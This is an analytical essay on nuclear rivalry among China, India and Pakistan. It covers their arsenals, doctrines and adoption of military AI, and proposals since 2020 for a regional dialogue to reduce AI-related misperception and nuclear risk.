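# A regional dialogue on military AI and nuclear risk in South Asia

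## China, India and Pakistan as nuclear rivals, and their military AI

China, India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed neighbours. China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, India in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. India has fought wars with both of the others and still disputes long stretches of border with them. All three are adopting military AI, a term that covers any military use of machine learning and autonomy, from software that sorts satellite images to weapons that select their own targets. Since 2020 several researchers have proposed a regional dialogue, meaning regular talks among the three states, or between two of them, on nuclear forces, nuclear doctrine and military AI. Topychkanov (2020) made an early version of the proposal in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

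### Two rivalries and a disputed label

India and Pakistan have fought several wars since the partition of British India in 1947, most of them over Kashmir. Both claim the territory, and each holds part of it. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) rate the conflict of May 2025 as the most significant between India and Pakistan in decades. China and India fought a border war in 1962, and in 2020 their soldiers killed one another in hand-to-hand fighting in the Galwan valley. China and Pakistan have no such dispute. China is Pakistan's main arms supplier, and Pakistan's nuclear forces exist to deter India.

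The three states plan against different enemies. Pakistan plans against India, while India plans against both Pakistan and China. According to Kristensen and Korda, India has invested more over the past decade in longer-range weapons that appear to be meant for China. Chinese strategists focus largely on the United States. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found US weapons and Western writing prominent in Chinese research on AI and nuclear risk. South Asian Voices (2026), an online journal on the region's security, describes the effect as a strategic chain, in which India's efforts to keep up with China alarm Pakistan.

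Many Indian experts object to the phrase "South Asia" in nuclear discussions because the region, as usually defined, includes India and Pakistan but not China. Topychkanov, who uses the term himself, concedes that it suits Pakistan's situation better than India's because it leaves out the country Indian authors rank as the greatest threat. The term is also politically awkward for India, since an Indian official who agrees to talks on "South Asian" nuclear risk partly accepts that the problem lies between India and Pakistan.

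### The arsenals

None of the three governments publishes the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda base the estimates below on observed forces and on how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium each state has probably produced.

| | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads, January 2025 | 600 | 180 | 170 |
| Warheads, January 2026 | 620 | 190 | 170 |
| Deployed warheads, January 2026 | 34 | 12 | 0 |
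| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | In service since 2014 | Agni-V, recently fielded | Ababeel, still in testing |
| Submarines with ballistic missiles | 6 | 3 | None |

The estimates of deployed warheads, 34 for China and 12 for India, need the most care because both are considerably uncertain. Warheads count as deployed if they are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. For decades China kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, and analysts assumed that India did the same, so either country would have had to prepare before a launch. The Chinese figure rests partly on US Defense Department reports and on what US officials told Kristensen and Korda in private. The Indian figure is an inference from India now keeping some missiles in sealed canisters and sending submarines on deterrence patrols. *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*,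 a commentary from the Indian think tank IMPRI, points out that India's government has acknowledged neither the deployment nor any change of doctrine.

China's expansion is the largest. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. China has also added launchers for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that is dual-capable, meaning it can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. India and Pakistan field dual-capable missiles too. A state under attack from such a missile cannot tell which kind of warhead is coming, and a state that destroys one in a conventional war may also destroy part of its enemy's nuclear force.

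India's new systems extend its reach. The Agni-V has a range of more than 5,000 kilometres and may carry up to three warheads. India reportedly commissioned its third missile submarine in April 2026, with eight launch tubes compared with four on each of the first two. The submarine missile now in service, the K-15, has a range of only 700 kilometres, so a submarine would have to come close to an enemy coast to use it. Its successor, the K-4, has a range of 3,500 kilometres. India tested the K-4 in December 2025, but it probably needs more tests before entering service.

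Pakistan's shortest-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, flies 70 kilometres, and the country has about 24 launchers for it. Its longest-range missile, the Shaheen-III, is still in development and would reach 2,750 kilometres. Pakistan is also developing a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, which Kristensen and Korda do not expect before 2027. It is still working on the Ababeel missile too, which went more than six years between tests. Pakistan's stockpile did not grow in 2025, but the country continues to accumulate material for more warheads.

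Missiles with several warheads matter because they could be used for counterforce, which means attacking a rival's military forces, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. Kristensen and Korda calculate that one such missile could destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. A government that fears such an attack has a reason to fire early in a crisis. The calculation applies less directly to India and Pakistan, which rely mostly on mobile launchers that an attacker would first have to find.

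### Three doctrines

India set out its nuclear doctrine in a short official statement in January 2003, which Saalman still has to rely on for the official account. India promises no first use, meaning that it will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and promises that this retaliation will be massive and inflict unacceptable damage. The one exception to no first use is that India may respond with nuclear weapons to a biological or chemical attack on India or on Indian forces anywhere. Only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise use.

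China's no-first-use pledge has no such exception. China repeated it in two white papers in 2025 and promised to keep its forces at the minimum that national security requires. A state that renounces the first strike depends on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. China long relied on hiding and protecting its missiles so that enough would survive. Since 2022, however, the US Defense Department has assessed that China is moving to an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch after its sensors detected incoming missiles but before they landed.

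That posture is consistent with a strict reading of the pledge, since China would fire only after an enemy had fired. But keeping the pledge would then depend on the sensors being right. Foreign planners also have trouble telling whether missiles kept ready for quick launch are meant for fast retaliation or for a first strike. Kristensen and Korda report wide discussion of whether the policy still holds, and note that China has reaffirmed it throughout, most recently in November 2025.

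Pakistan refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first, and it has never published a doctrine as formal as India's. Pakistani officials justify the refusal by pointing to the size of India's conventional forces, which they say Pakistan could not match in a long war. The Nasr is meant to offset that disadvantage by threatening Indian armoured units that have crossed the border. Pakistani strategists argue that a threat to use a small weapon on the battlefield is more credible than a threat to destroy a city. India counters with its 2003 doctrine, under which it would retaliate massively for even a small nuclear attack on its troops.

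It is uncertain whether India would destroy Pakistani cities, and expose its own, in response to a Pakistani strike on a column of tanks on Pakistani soil, or whether Pakistan would risk that reply by launching such a strike. The two doctrines leave open what would happen after Pakistan fired its first Nasr, and neither government has an interest in settling the question publicly.

### Short distances and disputed borders

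Strategic stability means that no side sees an advantage in striking first with nuclear weapons. American and Soviet strategists developed the idea for two states on different continents, whose land-based missiles would have taken about half an hour to reach the other side. India and Pakistan are so close that, in Topychkanov's judgement, they would have only a few minutes to assess a situation, decide and act.

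According to the US Defense Department, China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. China's large ground radars could then confirm the alert. Between India and Pakistan, even a system that fast might use up most of the available time before anyone began to check whether the alarm was real. China and India have somewhat longer, at least between their capitals, which are nearly 3,800 kilometres apart.

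A second difference is that the United States and the Soviet Union shared no land border, while China, India and Pakistan dispute significant sections of their land borders. Troops are stationed on both sides, and local clashes have repeatedly grown into crises. During the India–Pakistan crisis of February 2019, both air forces flew dual-capable combat aircraft.

Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan analyst who contributed a chapter to Topychkanov's volume, adds that neither superpower suffered terrorist attacks at home that it blamed on the other. He also points to the stability–instability paradox, which security experts often apply to India and Pakistan. Leaders who trust nuclear weapons to prevent a large war may feel freer to risk a small one. Measures that worked between Washington and Moscow therefore need to be adapted for South Asia.

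### Military AI by function

Saalman's survey of February 2026 gives a detailed public inventory of military AI in China and India, but it does not cover Pakistan. Because both governments disclose little, she works largely from technical journals, news reports and industry sources. Many entries record where AI could improve a weapon, without confirmation that it does. For example, pattern recognition would help the DF-26 missile strike moving ships, which is a reason to suspect that China has added it but does not confirm that it has.

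The strongest evidence of working systems concerns intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and analysis of information about a rival's forces. In April 2022 China equipped its Jilin-1 Earth observation satellite with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. A month later a Chinese satellite using AI tracked a US aircraft carrier. In 2024 details emerged that another satellite, the Taijing-4 03, had captured radar images of a US naval base. Analysts believe it is one of five satellites with AI processors on board to identify targets quickly.

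India's Rafale fighters reportedly have an AI processor from the French company Thales that handles airborne imagery up to 100 times faster than earlier models. It is unclear whether this counts as AI on a nuclear platform. Saalman lists the Rafale as nuclear-capable, while Kristensen and Korda's table for January 2026 assigns India's nuclear air role to the older Jaguar and Mirage 2000H. India also agreed in April 2025 to buy 26 naval Rafales, and the AI they will carry is no better documented.

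Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) directly affects nuclear deterrence because hiding is one of the main ways a state protects its second-strike capability. In a 2018 report that Saalman summarises, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers without finding every mobile missile launcher, if a government lost confidence that its launchers would survive. They were concerned about US reconnaissance, but the same reasoning would apply to Pakistan's concerns about India, or India's about China.

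Drones are the most visible category, and the one where prototypes are easiest to confuse with working equipment. China's BZK-005 reconnaissance drone has flown patrols over the East China Sea. Saalman describes the GJ-11, a stealthy combat drone, as a test model, and China is still developing very large underwater drones. Chinese units and institutes ordered software and sensors for drone swarms in 2020, but these orders do not show that any swarm entered service. India's stealthy combat drone, the Ghatak, is still in development and was waiting for funds in early 2025. Indian state laboratories are working on software that would let ground robots scout together, and an Indian company exhibited three underwater drones in 2020. India has not assigned a nuclear mission to any of its combat drones. Its official statements on military AI focus on border incursions, terrorism and smuggling.

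There is much less evidence of AI in air defence and early warning. The Indian company Grene Robotics has unveiled Indrajaal, an autonomous anti-drone system that could protect sites such as nuclear installations. Saalman found only a few Indian academic analyses of AI in missile defence. In China, the air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly done research on AI that predicts the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which are hard to track because they manoeuvre in flight. China's early-warning satellites are in orbit, but the US assessments describe how fast they work without attributing the speed to AI.

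Decision-support software helps commanders plan, compare options or absorb information. The Chinese army has contracted with 4Paradigm, which sells a machine-learning platform for decision making, and another company supplies the armed forces with an AI war game. Military researchers have connected an experimental system to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to prepare it for unpredictable human opponents. By 2025 the Chinese armed forces were also using the DeepSeek model for non-combat support.

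The Indian examples are further from the battlefield. The head of a defence laboratory said in February 2025 that the laboratory was using AI to streamline missile production, including that of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. India's navy is thought to be putting AI into the systems that monitor engines, power and damage on its next warships, including nuclear vessels. A 2022 report from the Department of Defence Production describes a wide range of military AI applications but does not use the word "nuclear".

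Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems a state uses to control its nuclear weapons and order their use. No public source shows that AI plays a part in launch decisions in China, India or Pakistan. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in NC3 worldwide is used mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, but these systems are among the most secret that states possess.

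Official promises are also limited. In November 2024 China's president, Xi Jinping, and the US president, Joe Biden, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's white paper a year later returned to vaguer wording, human control over "relevant" weapon systems. In India retired officers and academics discuss the question, but Saalman finds the government's AI task forces and envoys reluctant to discuss nuclear applications.

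Of the three countries, Pakistan has the least publicly known about its military AI. Saima Aman Sial, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, mentions in Topychkanov's volume a fully automated Strategic Command and Control Support System. "Automated" can describe ordinary software that moves and displays data, and Topychkanov could not establish who had developed the system or how much AI it contained. The Pakistan Air Force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, and Pakistan flies armed drones from China and Turkey. These facts suggest growing capacity but do not show which AI systems Pakistan has fielded. Comparisons with India are unreliable because little is known about Pakistan's programmes and the list of India's is incomplete.

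In 2020 Topychkanov called the adoption of military AI in both India and Pakistan "modest" by the standards of China, Russia and the United States. He blamed scarce resources, inefficient state industries and, in India's case, slow procurement. India's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics had been working on military applications for about two decades by then, but neither of the volume's Indian contributors named a product from the centre that was directly linked to nuclear forces.

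Saalman's list for India six years later is much longer and includes aircraft, ships, ground robots and factories. It is longer partly because it counts more broadly, including potential uses and systems with no nuclear role. "Modest" is probably out of date for India's conventional forces, but the public evidence on its nuclear forces has changed little. The clearest new case there is missile production. China does lead, though many of the Chinese contracts in the survey date from 2020, so the list may miss much of what China has done since.

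### Confidence-building measures and the tracks of diplomacy

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that rival states take to make their conduct more predictable to each other. Meegoda groups these measures into four kinds. Communication measures give the two sides a reliable way to talk, especially in a crisis, typically a hotline. Constraint measures restrict what forces may do, for instance by requiring that warheads be kept apart from missiles. Transparency measures share information, such as advance notice of a missile test. Verification measures let one side use inspections or technical means to check what the other has declared.

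The US and Russian nuclear risk-reduction centres, which Meegoda offers as a model, combine communication, transparency and verification. India and Pakistan already have some confidence-building measures, including hotlines and advance notice of ballistic missile tests.

The measures a meeting can produce depend on who attends it. Track 1 talks are held between officials, and only track 1 talks can commit a government. Track 2 talks bring together private experts, many of them retired officers and ambassadors, who can test ideas that no government has endorsed. Track 1.5 talks include both groups, and the officials usually attend in a personal capacity. Topychkanov judged that several track 2 dialogues on security among China, India and Pakistan had succeeded by 2020.

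## Who proposed a regional dialogue, and why

The proposal for talks on both nuclear weapons and AI dates from the April 2020 SIPRI volume that Topychkanov edited. It was the third regional volume of a two-year project, after one on Europe and North America and one on East Asia. The researchers held a workshop for each region. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the project's final report by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, drew on these workshops. The South Asian workshop met in Colombo on 25 and 26 February 2019, during the India–Pakistan crisis that followed an attack at Pulwama in Kashmir. Eight participants wrote for the South Asian volume: two Indians, a Pakistani, two Sri Lankans, two Russians and a Dutch researcher. None was Chinese, although the proposal includes China.

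### Three names behind the proposal

In his concluding chapter, Topychkanov writes that he, Saima Aman Sial and Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian specialist in strategic weapons, each recommend a regional dialogue as a confidence-building measure. The dialogue would cover nuclear modernisation and doctrine, including the role of AI. Their individual chapters support his account to differing degrees.

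Stefanovich comes closest to proposing a regional dialogue. He writes about AI in Russia's strategic forces and worries that other governments will misjudge those forces. He ends by asking that nuclear modernisation and doctrine, including machine learning and autonomy, become "a permanent topic of bilateral and multilateral discussions", but his conclusion does not mention South Asia. The recommendation in the final chapter follows his wording closely, so Topychkanov seems to have applied his general request to the region.

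In his own chapter on South Asia, Topychkanov finds that China, India and Pakistan lack the transparency and uninterrupted communication that might help them avoid armed conflict. The only new arrangement he suggests in the chapter is an agreement on cooperative aerial monitoring, similar to the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, under which states in Europe and North America allowed observation flights over their territory.

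Sial concludes her published chapter by asking states never to give up human control over strategic decisions and command systems. She gives much of the reasoning for a dialogue there but does not recommend one, though she may have done so at the workshop.

Neither of the Indian contributors is among the three. Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired rear admiral, asks for international safeguards on very destructive conventional weapons, and Kritika Roy, then at a government-funded institute in New Delhi, makes no diplomatic proposal. Most contributors agreed that the region's states should act now to reduce nuclear risk, but that is a weaker claim than support for a regional dialogue. The volume is poor evidence of Indian support for the talks.

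### From secrecy to talks

The argument begins with secrecy. Sial found hardly any published work on AI in the nuclear weapon systems of any state, including her own.

Sial points out that a state's nuclear posture may depend on what it believes about its rival's AI, whatever the rival has actually built. Her chapter also shows how such a belief forms. She infers from India's launch of 104 satellites on one rocket that India can put several warheads on one missile, and from its anti-satellite test of March 2019 that it will be able to hit long-range missiles in the future. When she also considers better surveillance and automatic target recognition, she concludes that Pakistan's deterrent would be in greater danger. She expects Pakistan would respond with stronger defences or more mobile launchers.

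Some of those inferences may be right. But Sial was estimating India's military capability from a space launch and a single test, and Pakistan could spend heavily in response to such an estimate even if it was wrong. India would then see new Pakistani launchers and have to guess their purpose.

Proponents also argue that the three states have no regular place to check these beliefs. India and Pakistan held a broad series of talks, the Composite Dialogue, from 2004 until 2008, when India froze them after the terrorist attack on Mumbai. According to *Disruptive technologies and South Asia*, published in The News in December 2025, the last structured talks on nuclear confidence-building measures had ended more than 13 years earlier. An arms control adviser at the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, wrote the article in a personal capacity. In Dawn's *Diplomacy,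 new war technology vital to deter India, say experts*, the Pakistani professor Zafar Nawaz Jaspal blames the deadlock for keeping existing measures from maturing.

China and India did hold an annual defence and security dialogue, which met for the ninth time in 2019, and experts from China, India and Pakistan took part in track 2 talks. Topychkanov considers a regional dialogue "relatively realistic" because several of those track 2 talks had succeeded. Yet he also reports that the three countries continued to avoid nuclear weapons and emerging technologies at such meetings. The talks therefore show that the experts will meet, but give little evidence of whether they would discuss the subjects he wants on the agenda.

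Finally, a dialogue requires less of governments than the alternatives, because they can attend without giving up a weapon or admitting an inspector. Topychkanov describes a doctrinal dialogue, together with greater transparency, as less ambitious than a ban and therefore more feasible. He also suggests that each state publish more about its own research on military AI, which it could do without a partner.

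The failure of earlier offers of restraint helps explain this modesty. Pakistan had proposed a strategic restraint regime, and India had offered a bilateral pact on no first use. A 2016 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment found that neither had made any progress, because each side could easily dismiss any measure that might weaken its deterrent as a sell-out of national security. Discussing doctrine is less threatening, but a careless answer about how a country hides its forces could still help the other side find them.

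Finally, Topychkanov suggests that AI might be "a separate chapter of a comprehensive dialogue on strategic stability". This makes sense because planners care about AI largely because of how it affects nuclear forces. Indian and Pakistani officials could not say much about AI in satellite surveillance without discussing the missile launchers that the satellites might find.

The disadvantage is that discussion of AI would have to wait for the wider talks, which Topychkanov himself says are hard to start. Pakistan would like a nuclear arms control agreement with India, but India is more concerned about China's arsenal, and China has shown no interest in exchanging data on nuclear weapons with India. A convener who wanted an early meeting might do better to begin with AI alone and accept a more limited discussion.

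### A ban on autonomous weapons

The volume also contains a rival proposal from Yanitra Kumaraguru, a law lecturer at the University of Colombo who coordinates the Sri Lankan arm of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She wants an international ban on developing, producing or using lethal autonomous weapon systems, which she defines as weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. She wants the ban in place before armies deploy these weapons widely.

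Her case is moral and legal. She argues that a machine cannot appreciate the value of the life it takes, and she doubts one could apply the rules of war, which require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive harm. One of her examples is a child who picks up a weapon at the roadside. If a machine kills that child, it is also unclear whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the commanding officer should be held responsible.

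Besides "killer robots", Kumaraguru's proposal would prohibit systems in which a person approves the machine's suggestions without understanding the situation. An operator would need enough information and time to make a legal and ethical judgement, and the ability to intervene immediately before the machine used force.

She cites as a precedent the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which states adopted pre-emptively. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN forum where governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The forum works by consensus, so a handful of states can block a decision. Kumaraguru is willing to negotiate a ban in another forum.

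Topychkanov replies in the concluding chapter that a ban on research and production appeals to neither India nor Pakistan. He thinks the two countries could hardly agree on the threat from autonomous weapons without first discussing it. He adds that no one in the history of nuclear arms control has banned or limited a technology while it was still in research and development. Limits usually came after states had tested, deployed and used a system, when it was clearer what to limit.

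He also asks how anyone would verify the ban, though he does not treat this as decisive. He takes the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a sign that a ban can begin without verification, and he proposes that states could later announce deployments in advance or confine them to agreed locations. He mainly objects to seeking a ban before holding talks, which he thinks might clear the way for limits on autonomous weapons later.

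The claim about India has some support in the volume. Kulshrestha argues that India needs "robotic sentinels", armed machines that could guard its long borders with less risk to its soldiers. The claim about Pakistan is harder to support. Sial's institute, the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS), published the proceedings of an Islamabad conference as *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2025). Zahir Kazmi, an arms control adviser at the Strategic Plans Division, said at the conference that Pakistan opposes developing and deploying fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. In submissions to the United Nations in April 2025, Pakistan asked for a binding instrument against such weapons.

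Pakistan's diplomatic support for a ban does not prove that it would sign one, because a government can safely support a ban that it expects others to block. But Topychkanov cites no Pakistani statement against a ban, and his reply needs at least that qualification.

Verification remains a problem. At the CISS conference, one speaker was asked how inspectors could check a ban when many platforms can switch between human and automatic control, and answered that they currently could not. Governments have not agreed on a definition of full autonomy, so inspectors would have no standard to test against.

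A larger difficulty is that the ban and the dialogue address different dangers. Kumaraguru is concerned with weapons that select and kill people without human control. Much of the AI that worries nuclear planners sorts satellite images, tracks submarines or advises commanders, and her ban would let an army keep all of it as long as people controlled the weapons. A successful ban would remove some of the most alarming systems from disputed borders, but Pakistan would still not know how well Indian satellites can find its launchers, so most of the case for talks would remain.

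### Whether the proposal came too early

In 2020, a sceptic could have cited the volume's own contributors to argue that there was little to discuss. Roy expected India to need many years, and probably another revolution in AI, before it put machine learning into mission-critical systems. The contributors did not believe that AI could cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future. Topychkanov concedes that the subject may look "marginal or at least premature".

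One reason he gives is that India had raised the problem at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva more than 30 years earlier, when its minister warned that command and control systems were in danger of "becoming increasingly automated". The quotation shows that the concern is old in New Delhi, which could help anyone inviting Indian officials, but it does not show that talks were urgent in 2020.

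Sial's point about perception is a better answer, because a rival can fear a system and build countermeasures years before the system works. Topychkanov adds that immaturity is itself a danger, because early surveillance and warning systems are more likely to raise false alarms. It is also easier to discuss how a technology should be used before armed forces have bought it and trained to use it.

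The historical record supports scepticism about formal limits. Andrey Pavlov, who teaches arms control at Saint Petersburg University, told the CISS conference that preventive arms control rarely succeeds and that most regimes came after a weapon had been deployed or used in battle. His point applies less to talks, which need no agreed definition and set no limits.

Since 2020 the objection has weakened more for India's conventional forces than for its nuclear ones. One speaker at the CISS conference said that South Asia was far behind the United States and China in the military use of AI, and that regional discussion often overstated how mature India's systems were. Yet the organisers' summary of the conference listed AI in India's defence modernisation as a serious challenge to Pakistan's strategic balance. Both could be true if the concern is about the future. Still, specialists in Islamabad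 evidently cannot tell from public sources how much AI India has in service, so talks could usefully establish whether adoption is low.

Political timing is now the more serious problem. Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, said in September 2026 that relations between India and Pakistan were perhaps colder than at almost any point since 1947. In her Straits Times article, *India-Pakistan ties* (2026), she argues that this is a reason for dialogue. Indian governments have often treated poor relations as a reason not to talk, as in the freeze of 2008, and an argument about AI is unlikely to change their minds by itself.

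### Proposals since 2025

Pakistani authors have made most of the recent proposals in which AI is a main topic. The CISS conference ended with a strong call for sustained regional dialogue on emerging technologies, according to its organisers. Speakers came from Pakistan, China, Russia and several Western countries, but the programme lists nobody from India.

Kazmi made the most specific regional proposal at that conference, a South Asian code of conduct on military AI. States would promise to keep human oversight of decisions and not to deploy fully autonomous weapons in crisis zones. They would also share some information voluntarily. The limit on autonomous weapons would apply part of Kumaraguru's ban regionally, so it would have to bind only the states that border each other.

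Other Pakistani authors differ mainly over the forum. The adviser writing in The News lists three possibilities: direct restraint between India and Pakistan, a cyber dialogue within the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (to which China, India and Pakistan all belong), and a revival of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation as a technical forum. In another article for The News, Yasir Hussain of CISS and the academic Dalir Khan prefer bilateral discussions, with particular attention to command and control. Mirza (2025), in the journal of the Islamabad Policy Research Institute, wants both bilateral and multilateral measures.

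These authors generally describe India as the leader of an AI arms race and Pakistan as the country that has to respond. Indian participants are unlikely to accept that description as the starting point for talks, particularly since India's planners are watching China.

Pakistan's government has put more effort into global forums. In September 2026, Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar welcomed the first UN dialogue on AI governance and backed a Chinese-led initiative for global cooperation, Geo News reported in *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*. Neither the dialogue nor the initiative requires India and Pakistan to negotiate with each other.

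The Indian proposals give AI a smaller role. Prasad (2025), in *India-Pakistan Nuclear Equation and Arms Control in South Asia*, an article for the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies in New Delhi, recommends regular meetings of senior Indian and Pakistani officials, supported by a permanent secretariat. She would also update the existing agreements on hotlines and missile tests. She cites AI, along with hypersonic missiles and cyber warfare, as a reason the old agreements no longer suffice. She would start with a modest arrangement between India and Pakistan and possibly add talks that include China. The article states her own view, so it shows only what an Indian defence institute will publish.

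Shrikhande (2026), a retired Indian rear admiral, is more doubtful. In a paper on naval rivalry for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, he considers new confidence-building measures at sea but calls them "relatively fragile guardrails". He thinks political motives influence how India and Pakistan behave much more than these measures do. If he is right, a dialogue could reduce accidents and misjudgements but do little about a crisis that one government chose to start.

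He Miao, of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, told the CISS conference that states should start with "soft" measures, such as white papers that set out their principles and red lines on new technologies, and non-binding exchanges between experts. He wants UN bodies to lead, with developing countries taking part as equals. The expert exchanges could include Indians and Pakistanis, but he did not propose a dialogue among China, India and Pakistan. He also insisted that no state should compromise its core security interests for the sake of consensus, which would leave China free to keep its nuclear forces off the agenda.

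Two of the three people named in 2020 returned to the subject at the same conference, and neither repeated the original proposal. Topychkanov called for renewed strategic dialogue between India and Pakistan, and separately between China and the United States, but did not mention talks between China and India. Stefanovich doubted that states could agree on transparency about AI in nuclear command systems, which he considers too sensitive to open up. He also said that declarations of responsible conduct lack credibility unless governments disclose what they do. He suggested publishing more strategic planning documents, including ones on AI, which is much less than the permanent discussions he had asked for five years earlier.

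Specialists from outside the region have tended to favour repairing the risk-reduction measures India and Pakistan already have. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), published by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues for crisis communications that work, a way to review existing measures, and nuclear talks shielded from political disputes. At the CISS conference, Olamide Samuel of the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation in Vienna, recommended better hotlines and wider advance notice of missile tests. He called communication the least costly measure available but said it still requires political will.

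A broader group wants talks for reasons that have little to do with AI. Chaudhry (2026), a former Pakistani foreign secretary, calls for ways to defuse tension during crises in *How do Pakistan and India go from conflict to dialogue?* Afzal (2026), in *India and Pakistan Need a New Strategic Dialogue*, reports that more than 100 prominent citizens of the two countries, including former diplomats, jointly appealed to their prime ministers. These people are potential allies for anyone organising an AI dialogue, and some have contacts that technical experts lack, but they would probably put Kashmir, terrorism or restoring ordinary diplomacy ahead of military AI.

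## Finding the misperceptions the talks should correct

A misperception is a mistaken belief about a rival's capabilities, intentions or current actions. Many do no lasting harm, but the ones that matter for a regional dialogue could lead a government to launch early, put its forces on alert or build weapons it would not otherwise want. Four recur in writing on the region: mistaking a false alarm for an attack, mistaking a drone or missile movement for preparation for an attack, overestimating the rival's ability to find hidden weapons, and mistaking an accident for an action the rival ordered.

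Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear specialist at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, sets out four ways AI could feed such beliefs (*How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, 2026). AI can make a state fear for the survival of its second-strike forces, make it fear for its nuclear command systems (NC3), shorten the time its leaders have to decide, and make it overestimate the rival's chances of winning. Shorter decision time gives leaders less chance to discover a mistaken belief, though it is not one itself.

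SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) examines AI outside nuclear weapon systems, mainly decision-support software and autonomy in conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces.

### A false alarm taken as real

An early-warning system can report an attack that is not happening. In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles, and the system gave the alert its highest confidence rating. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026), an opinion article for the US government's Irregular Warfare Center, argues that Petrov could overrule the machine because he knew how the satellites worked and how they might fail.

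An officer today may find that harder if the warning comes from a deep-learning model, because nobody may be able to work out why the model produced it. The model's developers also cannot train it on recordings of real nuclear missile attacks, because none exist. They have to use tests and simulations, and an unusual but harmless event may resemble neither.

A state might wrongly infer that its rival has launched missiles and respond by launching its own before the expected strike. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that China and India, which typically store warheads away from missiles, need longer to launch and so have longer to find the mistake. The newer estimates of deployed warheads suggest that this protection is shrinking, and any of the three states might move more warheads to their launchers in a crisis. Chernavskikh and Palayer also favour several layers of human authorisation,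 since each person who must agree can question the alarm.

Sethi accepts that software that collects and analyzes information faster might give leaders more time to think, but she worries that it would also speed up the fighting. She contrasts that pace with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both sides time to find a political settlement.

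### A platform mistaken for preparation to attack

Conventional and nuclear forces often share missiles, aircraft, satellites and command posts, which specialists call entanglement. US early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe a state that uses AI in a cyberattack on such a satellite to gain an advantage in a conventional war. The victim might respond as if the attacker were trying to disable its nuclear deterrent. They call this inadvertent escalation because the attacker did not expect to cross the other side's threshold.

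Autonomy makes the purpose of a platform harder to read. An uncrewed aircraft or submarine can wait near a border for much longer than a crewed one, so its presence is weaker evidence of when, or whether, an attack will come. If it is also dual-capable, an observer cannot tell whether it carries nuclear or conventional weapons. The observer may conclude that the rival is preparing a nuclear strike, or a conventional strike on nuclear forces. The natural response is to shoot the platform down, disperse missile launchers and raise the alert level. To the rival, dispersed launchers on alert also look like preparation for an attack.

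The war in Ukraine shows that such fears can have a basis. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer. The revised Russian nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

In South Asia this misperception mostly concerns conventional drones near nuclear sites, since neither India nor Pakistan is known to have nuclear-armed drones. Sahar Khan (2026) notes in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that armed forces first used drones to test radars and map air defences. A flight that only gathers such data looks the same on radar as one that prepares the way for bombers.

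### Overrating the rival's ability to find launchers and submarines

Mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding. AI could combine data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors, pick out patterns that analysts miss and pass locations to strike forces within minutes. A government that believes its rival can do this may keep missiles ready for quick launch, buy more of them or plan to fire early under what Sahar Khan calls "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure. Sethi quotes a warning in a 2018 paper from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that AI might work "just well enough to feed uncertainty".

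A state can also overrate its own AI. Sethi warns that a government with a first-use doctrine might believe it could disarm its enemy in a single strike and "end up making a huge miscalculation". She argues that no attacker can be certain of destroying every weapon, and that this doubt keeps deterrence working.

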